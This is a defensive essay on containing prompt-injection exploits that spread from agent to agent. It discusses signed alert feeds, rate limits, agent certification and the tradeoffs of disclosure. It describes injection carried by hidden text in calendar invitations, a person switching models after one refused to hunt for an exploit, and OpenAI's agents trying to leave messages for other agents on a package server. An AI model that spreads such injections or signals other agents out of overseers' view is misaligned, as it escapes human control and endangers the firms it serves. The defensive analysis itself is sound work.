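A developer's filter is the fastest way to protect many firms, but a bad filter also affects all of them. If the exploit's wording resembles an ordinary delivery notice, the filter could stop freight agents at all those firms from reading real ones. It would be safer to flag matches first and then block those that also make an agent do something suspicious, such as copying an incoming passage into several outgoing messages.

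Makers of agent software can often push a change to customers who never read alerts. WordPress did this in July, when it forced automatic updates on every site that supported them. To prepare for an outbreak, an agent's maker could build in a switch that remotely turns off a single connector. The switch would help even before anyone understood the exploit, but customers would need to agree to it in advance and know how to override it.

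Marketplaces and package registries can also act quickly. In the Nx attack, npm removed the bad versions a little over two hours after a user reported them, though anyone who had already installed one still needed a warning.

The operator can act without waiting for any of these companies, but a firm that depends on its agent won't want to switch it off completely. It needs a way to remove one permission, such as sending email to outsiders, while the agent keeps doing everything else. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better permission systems for agents third in importance, just behind information sharing. Chan and colleagues propose two other tools: oversight layers, which let a person step in before an agent acts, and rollbacks, which undo what it has done. A rollback could restore a deleted folder, though it couldn't retrieve a stolen customer list. Both tools are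 useful to a firm even if hardly anyone else adopts them.

### Alerts that software obeys

The hourly outbreak leaves no time for a person at each firm to read an alert on Monday morning and decide what to do. Network security already has automatic alternatives. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service that uses information from Amazon's decoy machines to block attacks at its customers' firewalls. AWS justifies the automation by claiming that attackers discover exposed systems within 90 seconds and try to exploit them within three minutes.

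A similar feed could make agent software stop reading attachments or hold outgoing email. But anyone who could forge an alert could shut down agents at thousands of firms, and if alerts could install software, the feed would spread an exploit more effectively than email. The response team should therefore sign each alert cryptographically, so that the receiving software can check who sent it and that nobody changed it in transit.

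A signed alert can still be wrong, because someone may have fooled the team with a malicious report or stolen its signing key. The software should therefore accept only a short list of reversible actions, such as blocking a specific text or holding messages to new recipients until a person checks them. Each action should expire after perhaps a day unless the team renews it, and no alert should be able to grant permissions, delete files or install anything. Ordinary code, not a language model, should carry out these actions.

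Some automatic protection needs no alert. For example, an operator could limit how many new recipients its agent can write to in an hour. If such limits halved the number of agents an exploit reached from each victim, they would reduce R as much as immunising half of all agents would. The limits would annoy firms that send a lot of legitimate email, so a broker would need a higher limit than a haulier, even though the broker's agent would be more dangerous if compromised.

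### Operators nobody has listed

No response team has a list of everyone who runs an agent. Firm C may not know that its scheduling software contains an agent, and someone who runs an open model at home may have no supplier to pass on a warning.

An outbreak with R = 4 would die out even if almost a quarter of agents stayed vulnerable, so a warning doesn't have to reach every agent. The team also doesn't need a list if the agent software checks for alerts itself. A program such as OpenClaw could download the signed feed every few minutes, and its users wouldn't have to register with anyone. The alerts still wouldn't reach people who have modified the program or switched off the check.

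Other firms can protect themselves from the agents that remain. Chan and colleagues suggest a certification system that would let agents avoid counterparts that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. During an outbreak, B's agent could decline messages from any agent that couldn't show it had the latest protection. This would contain an infected agent even if its operator never received the warning. But it would cut off some small firms simply for using an unusual product, and it would work only if many operators recognised the certificates. Email providers could help sooner by filtering known copies of the exploit before they reach any agent.

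### False alarms

Each false alarm makes the next warning less likely to work, and response teams will receive plenty of material that could cause false alarms. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 published exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, up 16.5 percent from the equivalent figure for 2024. Much of the growth was AI-generated code, some of which didn't work or was misleading. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames this kind of overload for the closure of some programmes that accept reports of flaws, including the one for cURL, a widely used data transfer tool.

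Accurate reports can overwhelm people too. Craig-Wood's project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention, so filtering out the rest would have saved him only about a quarter of the work.

Many false alarms are worth acting on if the response is cheap. Suppose that pausing an agent's email for two hours costs a haulier $200 in lost time, and that a compromise would cost it $50,000. The pause saves money on average if it has more than a 0.4 percent chance of preventing a compromise, so the haulier could tolerate well over a hundred false alarms for every real one. In practice, its staff would disable the feed long before they had received that many. The team should therefore reserve automatic pauses for exploits that it has reproduced or that several unrelated firms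 have reported, and send everything else for information only.

A feed limited to real attacks might be short enough for people to tolerate. Of the 495 exploited flaws in Garrity's data, 28 were in AI products, or about one a week. Those were conventional software flaws in products such as tools for building models and running agents, and nobody has a comparable count for prompt injections. But most firms would use only a few of the affected products, and their software could filter out alerts about the rest.

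### Does an alert teach attackers?

Attackers also read security notices, and AI helps them exploit what they read. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports on a system designed to do this. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly building exploits for published flaws, and thinks they may be using AI to analyse patches and announcements.

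Even a hint about a flaw may be enough for AI agents to find an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, whose agents found an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". When one AI model refused to look for it, he switched to one that would. According to Willison, strangers were probing Madhavapeddy's website about ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion.

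This is a strong argument against vague early notices of flaws that nobody has used yet. It's weaker once an exploit is spreading, because every victim's inbox already holds a copy. Withholding a notice may not keep a flaw secret anyway. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, reports an attempt to exploit October's embargoed PHP flaws four days before their public disclosure.

An alert could still lead a copycat to write a second exploit of the same kind. Madhavapeddy's agents could search public source code for the bug. A copycat who knows only that hidden text in calendar invitations works on some assistant would have to experiment, but automated tools for finding injections make that easier. The team should therefore look for advice that also works against variants. Stopping an agent from reading outside invitations protects a firm from the original exploit and most copies, whereas a filter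 for the original wording mainly shows a copycat what to change. If recipients can't do anything useful yet, the team should warn only the companies working on a fix.

### When there is nothing to patch

Some security specialists doubt that the tools of vulnerability disclosure fit agents. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs on agents that use access they shouldn't have. Krell says "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish" in these cases, because the failure lies in the agent's behaviour. He was arguing for SAFE, but the same point could count against an alert service, since a warning is of little use to people who have no patch to install.

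Recipients may still have something they can change. SAFE might publish reference configurations, for example, which a firm could apply without altering the model. A shared warning text might also work, as it did in the mind-virus experiments. The response team would write it, and the makers of agent software would add it to their products' standing instructions, so that no agent had to accept it from an incoming message.

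A shared test would show whether the warning worked on a particular agent. Suppose C runs the team's harmless version of the exploit 20 times with the new paragraph in place. If the agent never obeys, C can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 14 percent. If a compromised agent typically wrote to five others, all like C's, R would be at most 0.7 and the outbreak would shrink.

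C would have to repeat the test whenever the exploit or the model changed. The paragraph could also make the agent reject real bookings. C could check for this by also testing the agent on ordinary messages. If the team sent out a new paragraph every week, the standing instructions would soon be full of old warnings, so each warning needs an expiry date.

Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable thing to share, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. A report could describe an agent's attempt to leave messages for other agents on a package server, as OpenAI's agents did. Another developer could search its own logs for the same behaviour that afternoon and block that use of the server without knowing why the agents had tried it.
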